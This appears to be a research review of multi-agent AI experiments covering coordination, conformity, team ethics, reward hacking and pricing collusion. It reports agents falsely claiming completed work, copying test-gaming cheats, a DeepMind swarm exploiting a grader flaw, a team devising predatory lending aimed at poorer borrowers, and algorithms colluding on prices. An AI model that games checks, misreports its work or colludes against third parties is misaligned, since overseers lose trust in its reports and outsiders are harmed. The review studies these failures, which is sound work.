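The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular types of bug, which probably helped. But they differed from the independent agents both in being able to talk to each other and in being free to search anywhere. A third set of agents, free to search anywhere but unable to talk, would show how much talking added. In this task, an agent that misses a bug also doesn't spoil another agent's work. The group's result is therefore nearly the sum of the agents' contributions, as in the additive case where corrigibility carries over to the group.

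### Building software together

Poor coordination does more harm in larger software projects, because each agent's code has to work with everyone else's. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of roles, and gave others a chief executive who assigned the work. How the groups were organized made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow.

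The researchers measured coordination in two ways. They tracked the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common codebase) that the group merged. They also tracked code sharing, or how much of the code in the files an agent worked on was written by other agents. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because the typical agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged a high share of their pull requests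 and shared a relatively large amount of code.

Keeping to one's own files is often sensible, and human programmers do it too, but it makes a high merged share weak evidence of teamwork. A successful merge also doesn't show that the code works. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), Xia, Wu and Park used hidden tests to detect changes by separate coding agents that merged cleanly but misbehaved when combined.

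*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

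The agents could message each other and spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. Messages reduced clashes between edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case the agents carefully agreed who would edit which lines, but failed because they hadn't discussed what values the code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 26%, communication broke down, often because a question went unanswered. In the remaining 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check to the code and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. The first two causes look like a lack of skill. A false report is closer to a failure of alignment, though the agent may have believed what it reported.

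A later experiment separates poor programming from poor coordination more cleanly. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) imagined two developers who each send an agent to change the same program without knowing about the other. One program can satisfy both developers' requests, so their interests don't conflict. In "contradictory" tasks, the obvious solutions rewrite the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants an option to reverse its order. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together, as when one agent writes a function and the other writes code that uses its output.

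The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 produced a program that satisfied both requests:

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent handles both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents work one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, with messages and a copy of the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| Two at once, with the best messaging set-up | 32% | 77% |
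| Two at once, told only that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

A single agent that failed at both requests had nearly always written code that didn't do what the tests required. But when two agents worked in parallel on contradictory tasks, 58% of the failures occurred because no way of combining their code passed both sets of tests, even though each agent's code passed its own. Mediratta and colleagues found a similar gap on contradictory tasks with three openly available models, so the gap isn't unique to Claude.

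The agents mostly discussed the right subject, but too late. About a third of messages went unread, and agents read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Agents that knew the other's request usually agreed on who would own the disputed code. Runs with such an agreement passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. This suggests the agents lack skills, particularly in timing and dividing the work. The tasks were chosen because they require coordination, so the results can't show how often real developers' agents would have these problems.

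When two agents worked one after the other, the second overwrote the first one's code in 30% of handovers if it could see the history of edits, and in 15% if it could not. The transcripts suggest that the second agent often compared the earlier edits with its own request and took them for failed attempts to fulfil it. This finding is harder to classify than the others. In the thin sense of alignment, an agent that does this is trying to serve its principal, but the other developer, whose feature was overwritten, might reasonably expect an aligned agent to ask first.

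### Pooling what each agent knows

Agents that share a goal can also reach a bad decision because each knows something the others don't. Psychologists use the "hidden profile" task to study this in people. Every member of a group receives common facts that favour a wrong option, plus a private fact. The right option becomes clear only if the members combine their private facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to shelter. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact of its own: the first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam is about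 to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill as the remaining route.

In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two investments, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time. The other models' groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts all their members had misled most of them, and discussion didn't correct the error.

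Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models from 2025. On 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Human participants showed the pattern too on three of the tasks, answering correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

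To find out where the groups went wrong, the researchers made every agent reveal everything it knew in its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6% and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could reason well enough once the facts were shared, but they had failed to share them. Only telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was much less effective, and their groups reached just 46.7% on the three original tasks.

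The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether more capable models will fix this. Anthropic found that performance rose with the model's intelligence. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model did, and versions of GPT-5 did little better than smaller models. Anthropic compared models from one developer, whereas Li and colleagues compared four families, whose differences in training may have hidden any effect of general ability.

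Hidden-profile tasks are artificial because the facts that all the agents share are designed to mislead. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built team decision tasks from real contracts, financial filings, medical papers and code. Across eight models, splitting the key facts among a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when each agent had to find its own facts in the source documents. More communication could also lower the success rate. In one test on tax questions, some agents had documents but none of the key facts, and deleting their messages raised the team's success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%.

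Park and colleagues then trained small models using only a score for the team's final decision. On contract questions, the agent in charge learned to consult every colleague, and the average score rose from about 12% to 22%. On merger agreements, which it hadn't trained on, it still consulted everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%, so learning to ask everyone was evidently easier than learning to use the answers. Coordination still seems at least partly trainable, which supports treating these failures as a lack of skill.

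### Whom to trust

An agent that pools information also has to judge whether it is true. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on four scripted "scouts", each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could eventually notice the liar contradicting the others. In the route-choosing version, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lying rate increased, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

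Making agents more sceptical might reduce this problem, but it would tend to worsen the hidden-profile failures, which call for more trust. When three colleagues agree and a fourth contradicts them, the fourth may hold the deciding fact in a hidden-profile task but is probably the liar in the scout task. An agent with one general level of trust gives the fourth colleague the same weight in both cases, so a level that works for one task will tend to fail in the other.

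To do well on both tests, the agent has to consider where each report comes from. Three colleagues who repeat the same common facts provide hardly more evidence than one, while three scouts who have each observed the same road provide much more. Anthropic compares this with how courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness, and notes that agents have no equivalent institutions and no reputation to lose. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so improving one kind of judgement doesn't have to damage the other.

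In an experiment, Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the rest. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%. The Gemini agents had already been sharing their information well, and the added dissent interfered with this.

Misjudging sources is mainly a failure of skill, since the agent wanted the right answer and was fooled. It still matters for alignment, because an agent that believes whatever other agents report can do harm on behalf of whoever misleads it, even if it is faithful to its own principal.

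### Classifying the failures

Cemri and colleagues made an early attempt to classify such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They studied recordings of agent teams at work and built a language-model judge to label recordings on a larger scale. Mediratta and colleagues summarise the result as 14 failure modes, which concern the design of the system, "inter-agent misalignment" and the checking of finished work. Here "inter-agent misalignment" refers to failures of coordination between agents working on a shared task, and doesn't imply that any of them had a goal its principal would reject. Cemri and colleagues also tried fixes in two case studies and concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions.

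In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) extended this work to newer models and to agents that each hold private files and act for different principals. They analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, about three-quarters of them cooperative, and identified 20 failure modes. Whether an agent contacted its colleagues depended mostly on the task's wording. An agent asked for a colleague's document if the instructions named that document, but otherwise it often worked alone, even when it had a directory of colleagues.

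No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. One lead agent accepted text that a colleague said it had copied from websites, and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. This seems to conflict with a suggestion by Khatua and colleagues that agents coordinate badly because their training makes them too reluctant to believe what they can't verify. The two can be reconciled, because an agent can believe a claim without acting on it. For example, it may accept that its colleague has changed a file and still write its own code as if nothing had changed. But the suggestion is a hypothesis, whereas Shekkizhar and colleagues looked directly for whether agents checked claims.

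Most of the failures in the cooperative scenarios look like a lack of skill or initiative, but a few are more troubling. In an antitrust case, the lead agent said that an expert's report had not been provided, but a colleague it had never contacted had the report. In a contract negotiation, a specialist told its own team's lead that a document was "Approved and filed", but the lead could find no record of approval. Either statement could be a mistake or a deception, and Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outsider can't tell which without the logs of what each agent did.

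The final score often doesn't reveal such conduct, because a lead agent can score well for a long report while ignoring the other agents or misstating what they hold. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each agent separately against its own principal's instructions. Their partly automated labelling may have missed some failures, and their results show which failures occur but not how common each one is.

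## Experiments on emergent collective behaviour

In the coordination experiments, groups mostly failed at the task itself. A group can also complete its task while behaving in ways its members wouldn't alone. To show this, an experiment has to compare the group with the same agents working separately. It also matters whether the members were aligned beforehand, since a bad result from misaligned agents is no surprise. Finally, it matters whether the effect requires contact between agents, because cutting off communication won't prevent a result that many copies of one model would produce independently.

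### Many copies of one model

Copies of the same model tend to make the same choices when they get similar instructions. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate line of work on the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, where each agent had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

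Shared taste in names does little harm, but shared mistakes can do a lot. Suppose 100 agents each make an error on 1% of tasks. On average there will be 100 × 0.01 = 1 error per task, whether or not the agents tend to err together. What changes is the variance, the average squared distance from that average:

- If the agents err independently, the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99.
- If they are identical and always err together, it is 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99.

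Independent agents will usually make between zero and three errors, and the chance of ten or more at once is below one in a million. Identical agents make no errors 99% of the time and 100 errors the other 1%. A hospital could cope much more easily with one wrong prescription at a time than with a hundred on the same morning.

Real copies fall somewhere in between. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance is 0.99 × (1 + 99ρ). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 10.8, nearly eleven times the variance for independent agents. Testing one agent reveals the 1% error rate but not the correlation. A developer could estimate the correlation without having the agents interact, by running several copies separately on the same tasks and comparing their mistakes.

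Similar choices do the most damage when the agents share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. The agents affected one another only through the queue. Talking might have helped, and Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules.

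These examples show that copies behave alike, but not whether they are aligned. Even perfectly aligned copies would clash if they all chose the same branch name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different information and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### When agents follow the majority

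Agents that can see each other's answers may become even more alike. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of usually 50 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory of earlier steps. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

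The experiment compared groups that started evenly split between two opinions with groups that started with a lopsided majority. One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved towards gender self-identification from an even split. But when 90% of the agents started out supporting biological sex classification, virtually every run ended with nearly all of them supporting it. When the opinions were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running on the same model ended up supporting renewable energy whatever the initial split.

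De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, meaning the number of agents that support opinion A minus the number that support B, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1. The number h is the agent's own leaning, positive if it favours A. The number β measures the pull of the majority, and an agent with a β of 0 chooses at random. This formula, which physicists also use for magnets, fitted almost every model and pair of opinions.

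Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, each agent chooses A about 60% of the time. When 90% support B, m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. That is less than the 10% who currently support A, so support for A keeps falling until about 97% of the group supports B, even though every member leans towards A. If the leaning is stronger, with h at 0.3, an agent facing the same 90% majority chooses A 12% of the time. Support for A then grows, and the group eventually switches to A.

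A group can get stuck in this way only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, this limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the side they leaned against. The limit correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed there from those for which they recovered.

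The formula also predicts tipping points. The researchers added "stubborn" agents that always supported one opinion, then removed them. With the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents pushed a group of 50 ordinary agents to the opposite opinion, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. With renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In the worked example (β = 2, h = 0.1), the study's equations give a tipping point of 0.28 stubborn agents per ordinary agent, so 15 would be enough to tip a group of 50 that supports A. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% stubborn agents were needed for some pairs.

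The study's experiments don't establish that the agents were individually aligned, although its abstract describes them that way. The researchers estimated each model's leaning from the same group prompts, not from a separate test, and counted a group as misaligned if it ended up opposed to that leaning. By this definition, a group of agents that lean towards cats is misaligned if it settles on dogs. Many of the political pairs have no agreed right answer either. The wording of the prompt also shifted the estimates enough to move some pairs across the limit.

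Much of the effect can occur without a real group, because each agent responds to the list of opinions in its prompt. De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could invent that list to manipulate a single agent. A developer could therefore test one agent for conformity by showing it made-up majorities. The opinion lasts after the stubborn agents leave only in a real group, because the remaining agents keep showing one another the majority opinion they follow.

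### Preferences that appear only in groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few encounters. The researchers measured an agent's individual bias by how often it picked each word before it had any memories, and the group's bias by how often repeated runs ended with everyone using each one.

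The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, with 24 agents in each group. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' individual bias, sometimes produced a clear group preference among agents that started out neutral, and sometimes reversed the original preference. For instance, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but two models' groups settled on "her" and two on "his".

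A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice reveals only part of its policy. A model may favour neither word when its memory is empty, but still respond more strongly to a success with one than with the other. Interaction creates the memories that bring out this difference. Flint and colleagues could predict the groups' behaviour by recording a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory. They ran the large simulations on these stored probabilities, after checking that the results closely matched those of live models. The group preference was already present in the individual policy, but a test with an empty memory would have missed it.

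Group size also mattered. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the agents' small reactions to their memories steadily favour one word. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups examined to 100% in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A safety test on ten agents could therefore be misleading about how a thousand would behave.

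The individual measurements make this stronger evidence of emergence than the conformity study, but they concern preferences between words, which aren't a full test of alignment. The effect depends on interaction, since agents would otherwise keep their original preferences.

Agents can also give an opinion more weight because of who holds it. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 15 risks, two of which concern this kind of influence. In repeated discussions, the majority's view prevailed even when the moderator initially opposed it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, later agents consistently abandoned plans that met the required standards in favour of the authority's position. The agents weren't pursuing selfish goals, but they reached consensus by giving more weight to who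 supported a view than to the evidence for it.

Another group of risks concerns how agents adapt, or fail to adapt, to their roles. Agents with fixed roles often carried on with their own jobs when the instructions were ambiguous or conditions had changed, without asking for clarification. Performance was worst when the division of work was moderately ambiguous. Agents followed clear roles and worked out their own arrangement when roles were very vague, but partial instructions interfered with both. The remaining risks include collusion and competition for scarce resources, which involve mixed incentives.

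Huang and colleagues repeated each simulation many times and changed only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom or who appeared to be in charge, while keeping the agents' roles and goals fixed. This design gives good evidence that the interaction matters, but it doesn't establish that the agents were aligned to begin with.

### Teams that divide the work

Shen and colleagues compared teams and single agents on tasks where profit conflicted with ethics. In ten of their twelve tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies such as Volkswagen, which had cheated on emissions tests. The other two were programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles that would get as many views as possible, and false stories tended to get more views. The other was to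 decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The consultancy teams had managers, specialists and interns who communicated by email. The single agent ran on the same model and received the same request. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave it the list of roles and asked it to imagine the team's discussions before writing. A language model scored each proposal for business value and ethics, judging ethics against the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the programming tasks, the ethics score was calculated from the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed.

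With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher for business and lower for ethics than single agents, on average. One client was a bank that earned most from poorer borrowers who kept extending their loans, and wanted to earn more. The single agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed products to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team scored 0.8 and 0.35. It proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, sending them automatic refinancing offers, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme against regulators.

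Single agents scored higher on ethics than teams partly because they refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. On the original seven-point scale, single agents led by 2.92 points. When the researchers left out the refusals, the lead was still 2.27. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. On average, the raters gave the single agents' proposals 0.72 for ethics and the teams' 0.38. The raters' scores agreed only moderately with the language model's but showed the same gap.

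Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, tended not to. Some agents ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders out of later discussions. Others added warnings to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. On the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise false stories even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

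The size of the gap depended on the model. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than the single agents', for two versions of Claude:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model almost closed the gap between single agents and teams on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. Better training of individual agents can therefore carry over to teams, but it didn't do so reliably.

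Sonnet 4 had a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did, but the two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. This doesn't mean that their teams were safe, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both as a single agent and in teams, and GPT-5 mini teams struggled to do the work at all, partly because agents often failed to format their emails correctly. OpenAI also trains its models to different standards from those in Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers graded the models against OpenAI's own published specification, they again found differences in only some scenarios.

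Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that the individual agents were aligned beforehand, because a single Opus 4.1 agent mostly followed its developer's guidelines on the same twelve tasks. This doesn't show that the agent was aligned in general. Running more copies separately wouldn't produce the gap, since each copy would see the whole request, as the single agent did.

It is less clear whether the agents had to influence one another or whether dividing the work was enough. An agent asked only to project revenue may see nothing to object to, whether or not it has colleagues. Across 90 different consultancy teams, who could email whom made little difference, which suggests that dividing the work matters a lot. But agents that objected were excluded, which shows that communication played a part too. Testing a team whose specialists never communicate, with a program that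 combines their reports, would help separate the two causes.

### How one agent's cheating spreads

The teams' misconduct emerged from how they divided and reviewed their work. Bad behaviour can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents in total, fixing the methods and predictions before collecting the data. Every agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, along with instructions not to cheat and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to make the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

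Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced this higher rate, which Vaid describes as spontaneous cheating, to the team's instructions rather than the presence of teammates. One sentence in the instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated even when working alone, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

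Exposure to a teammate's cheating had a separate and larger effect. Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record and varied their number. The table shows the share of agents that then cheated:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
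|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So not all current models have this weakness, though one good result doesn't establish how Anthropic's models behave in general. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

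Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, though they were much more likely to copy one marked as accepted. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

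Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and some did cite the acceptance as their reason for copying. The cheat also gives them code that passes a test they couldn't pass honestly. A rejected cheat still gives them that code, which would explain why rejection didn't stop the copying. If so, removing rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them. Vaid leaves that for future research.

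The cheating carried over to new tasks, but only while the agent could still see the earlier conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. The models' weights never changed, so the effect came from what the agents read. It remains unknown whether such cheats would have a lasting effect if developers later trained models on them.

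Vaid then built 12 networks, each with 256 agents working over five rounds. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of ordinary agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

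The difference between 44% and 2% may overstate how much agents influenced one another. Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid didn't choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. If a problem made cheating easy, the agents working on it would cheat more and also have more cheating neighbours. Seeing honest colleagues fail also had some effect. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none did with an empty record. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. The cheating in the networks didn't persist, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

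Most agents followed the rule before they saw any cheating, at least when their instructions lacked the sentence about acceptance. The change in their behaviour is therefore informative, but obeying a rule about programming tests is a narrow measure of alignment. More copies alone wouldn't produce the effect, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

Copying a cheat doesn't strictly require a second agent either. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. As with conformity, a developer can test for this weakness by giving a single agent an invented record. In a real group, though, each agent that copies the cheat can expose others to it.

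### Cheats and objectors in DeepMind's swarm

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how cheating spread in a group of AI agents where nobody had planted it. The team had set out to study how agents collaborate, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). It gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could send messages, post on a bulletin board and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the automatic grader.

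The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt, but only the grader enforced this. In just under an hour, the agents honestly solved 37 of the 71 problems. Then a stuck agent found a flaw in the grader. Its method entered the library as a successful proof, and within 27 minutes no unsolved problems remained. About 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter objected by checking others' work, filing complaints or refusing to take part.

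Vaid's results suggest why the objections didn't stop the cheating. In one experiment, an honest agent warned the team in its chat about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. In DeepMind's run, the grader had already accepted the cheat by the time other agents could find it in the library. Vaid also notes that the agents that reported the cheating had no tools to stop it.

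The DeepMind run is more realistic than the planted records, because an agent found the flaw by itself while doing difficult work. But it is a case study, so it is weaker evidence about causes. Several copies of the same model might find the same flaw independently, so the researchers would need a similar group without a library to find out how much the library contributed. They would also need to know how often a single agent cheats on these problems before concluding that individually aligned agents misbehaved as a group.

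The run also shows that copies of one model don't always act alike. All 100 agents ran on the same model under the same ban on cheating, but each had its own mathematical persona and history of successes and failures. Some cheated, others objected, and about 60 or more did neither.

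## Experiments on mixed incentives: conflict, collusion and shared resources

Agents that share a goal usually do better by cooperating, but when agents serve different principals, their cooperation can harm people outside the group. For example, customers pay more when shops' agents agree to limit competition. Cooperation can also be beneficial, as when fishing agents preserve the fish stock by agreeing to limit their catch. Researchers therefore have to decide whose interests count before they call a result good or bad.

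A single agent is also a poor baseline here, because one agent that set every shop's prices would be a monopolist. Researchers instead compare the agents' prices with the prices game theory predicts for competing sellers.

### Why competition should lower prices

Economists often study competition with the Bertrand game, in which sellers choose their prices at the same time and buyers then decide where to buy. Suppose two shops each pay 10 for the same toaster, and every buyer goes to the cheaper shop. If one shop charges 15, the other can charge 14.99 and win every sale. The first then does better at 14.98, and so on until the price reaches its equilibrium, at or just above 10.

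If the products differ slightly, some buyers stay with a dearer seller, and the competitive price settles somewhat above cost. Several of the studies below use a market of this kind. Each unit costs the seller 1, and with two sellers charging p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. The competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. For every 100 customers, each seller earns about 22 at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65, it earns 41 and the other earns 20. Each seller is therefore tempted to undercut the other, just as each fishing company was tempted to overfish. Undercutting benefits customers, since about 6% of them buy nothing at the competitive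 price, compared with 27% at the monopoly price.

### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the first clear demonstration that pricing algorithms can learn to collude by themselves. They used Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error and involves no language model. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and remembered what both sellers had charged in the last round. For each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each of its 15 options. After every round it updated one of these estimates:

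new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + γ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight given to the latest result, and γ is the discount factor, set at 0.95. If α is 0.15, the old estimate is 5 and the expression in the last bracket equals 6, the new estimate is 5.15. At first the algorithms chose prices at random, and over time they relied more on their estimates.

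Once their behaviour had settled, the algorithms earned the competitive profit plus 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since an algorithm that learned badly might miss its chance to undercut. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after one algorithm cut its price. The other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to the old prices. The researchers also tested algorithms with no memory of past prices, which couldn't retaliate, and these made only modest extra profits. When γ fell to 0.35, so that future profits and thus retaliation mattered little, the extra profit dropped from over 80% to 16%. The high prices therefore depended on the prospect of punishment, which also sustains restraint in the repeated fishing game.

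The main doubt about this result was how slowly the algorithms learned. With typical settings they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or over 2,300 years at one price change a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few companies would accept a long period of random pricing.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that period of trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was an AI. The agents could not communicate, but they quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

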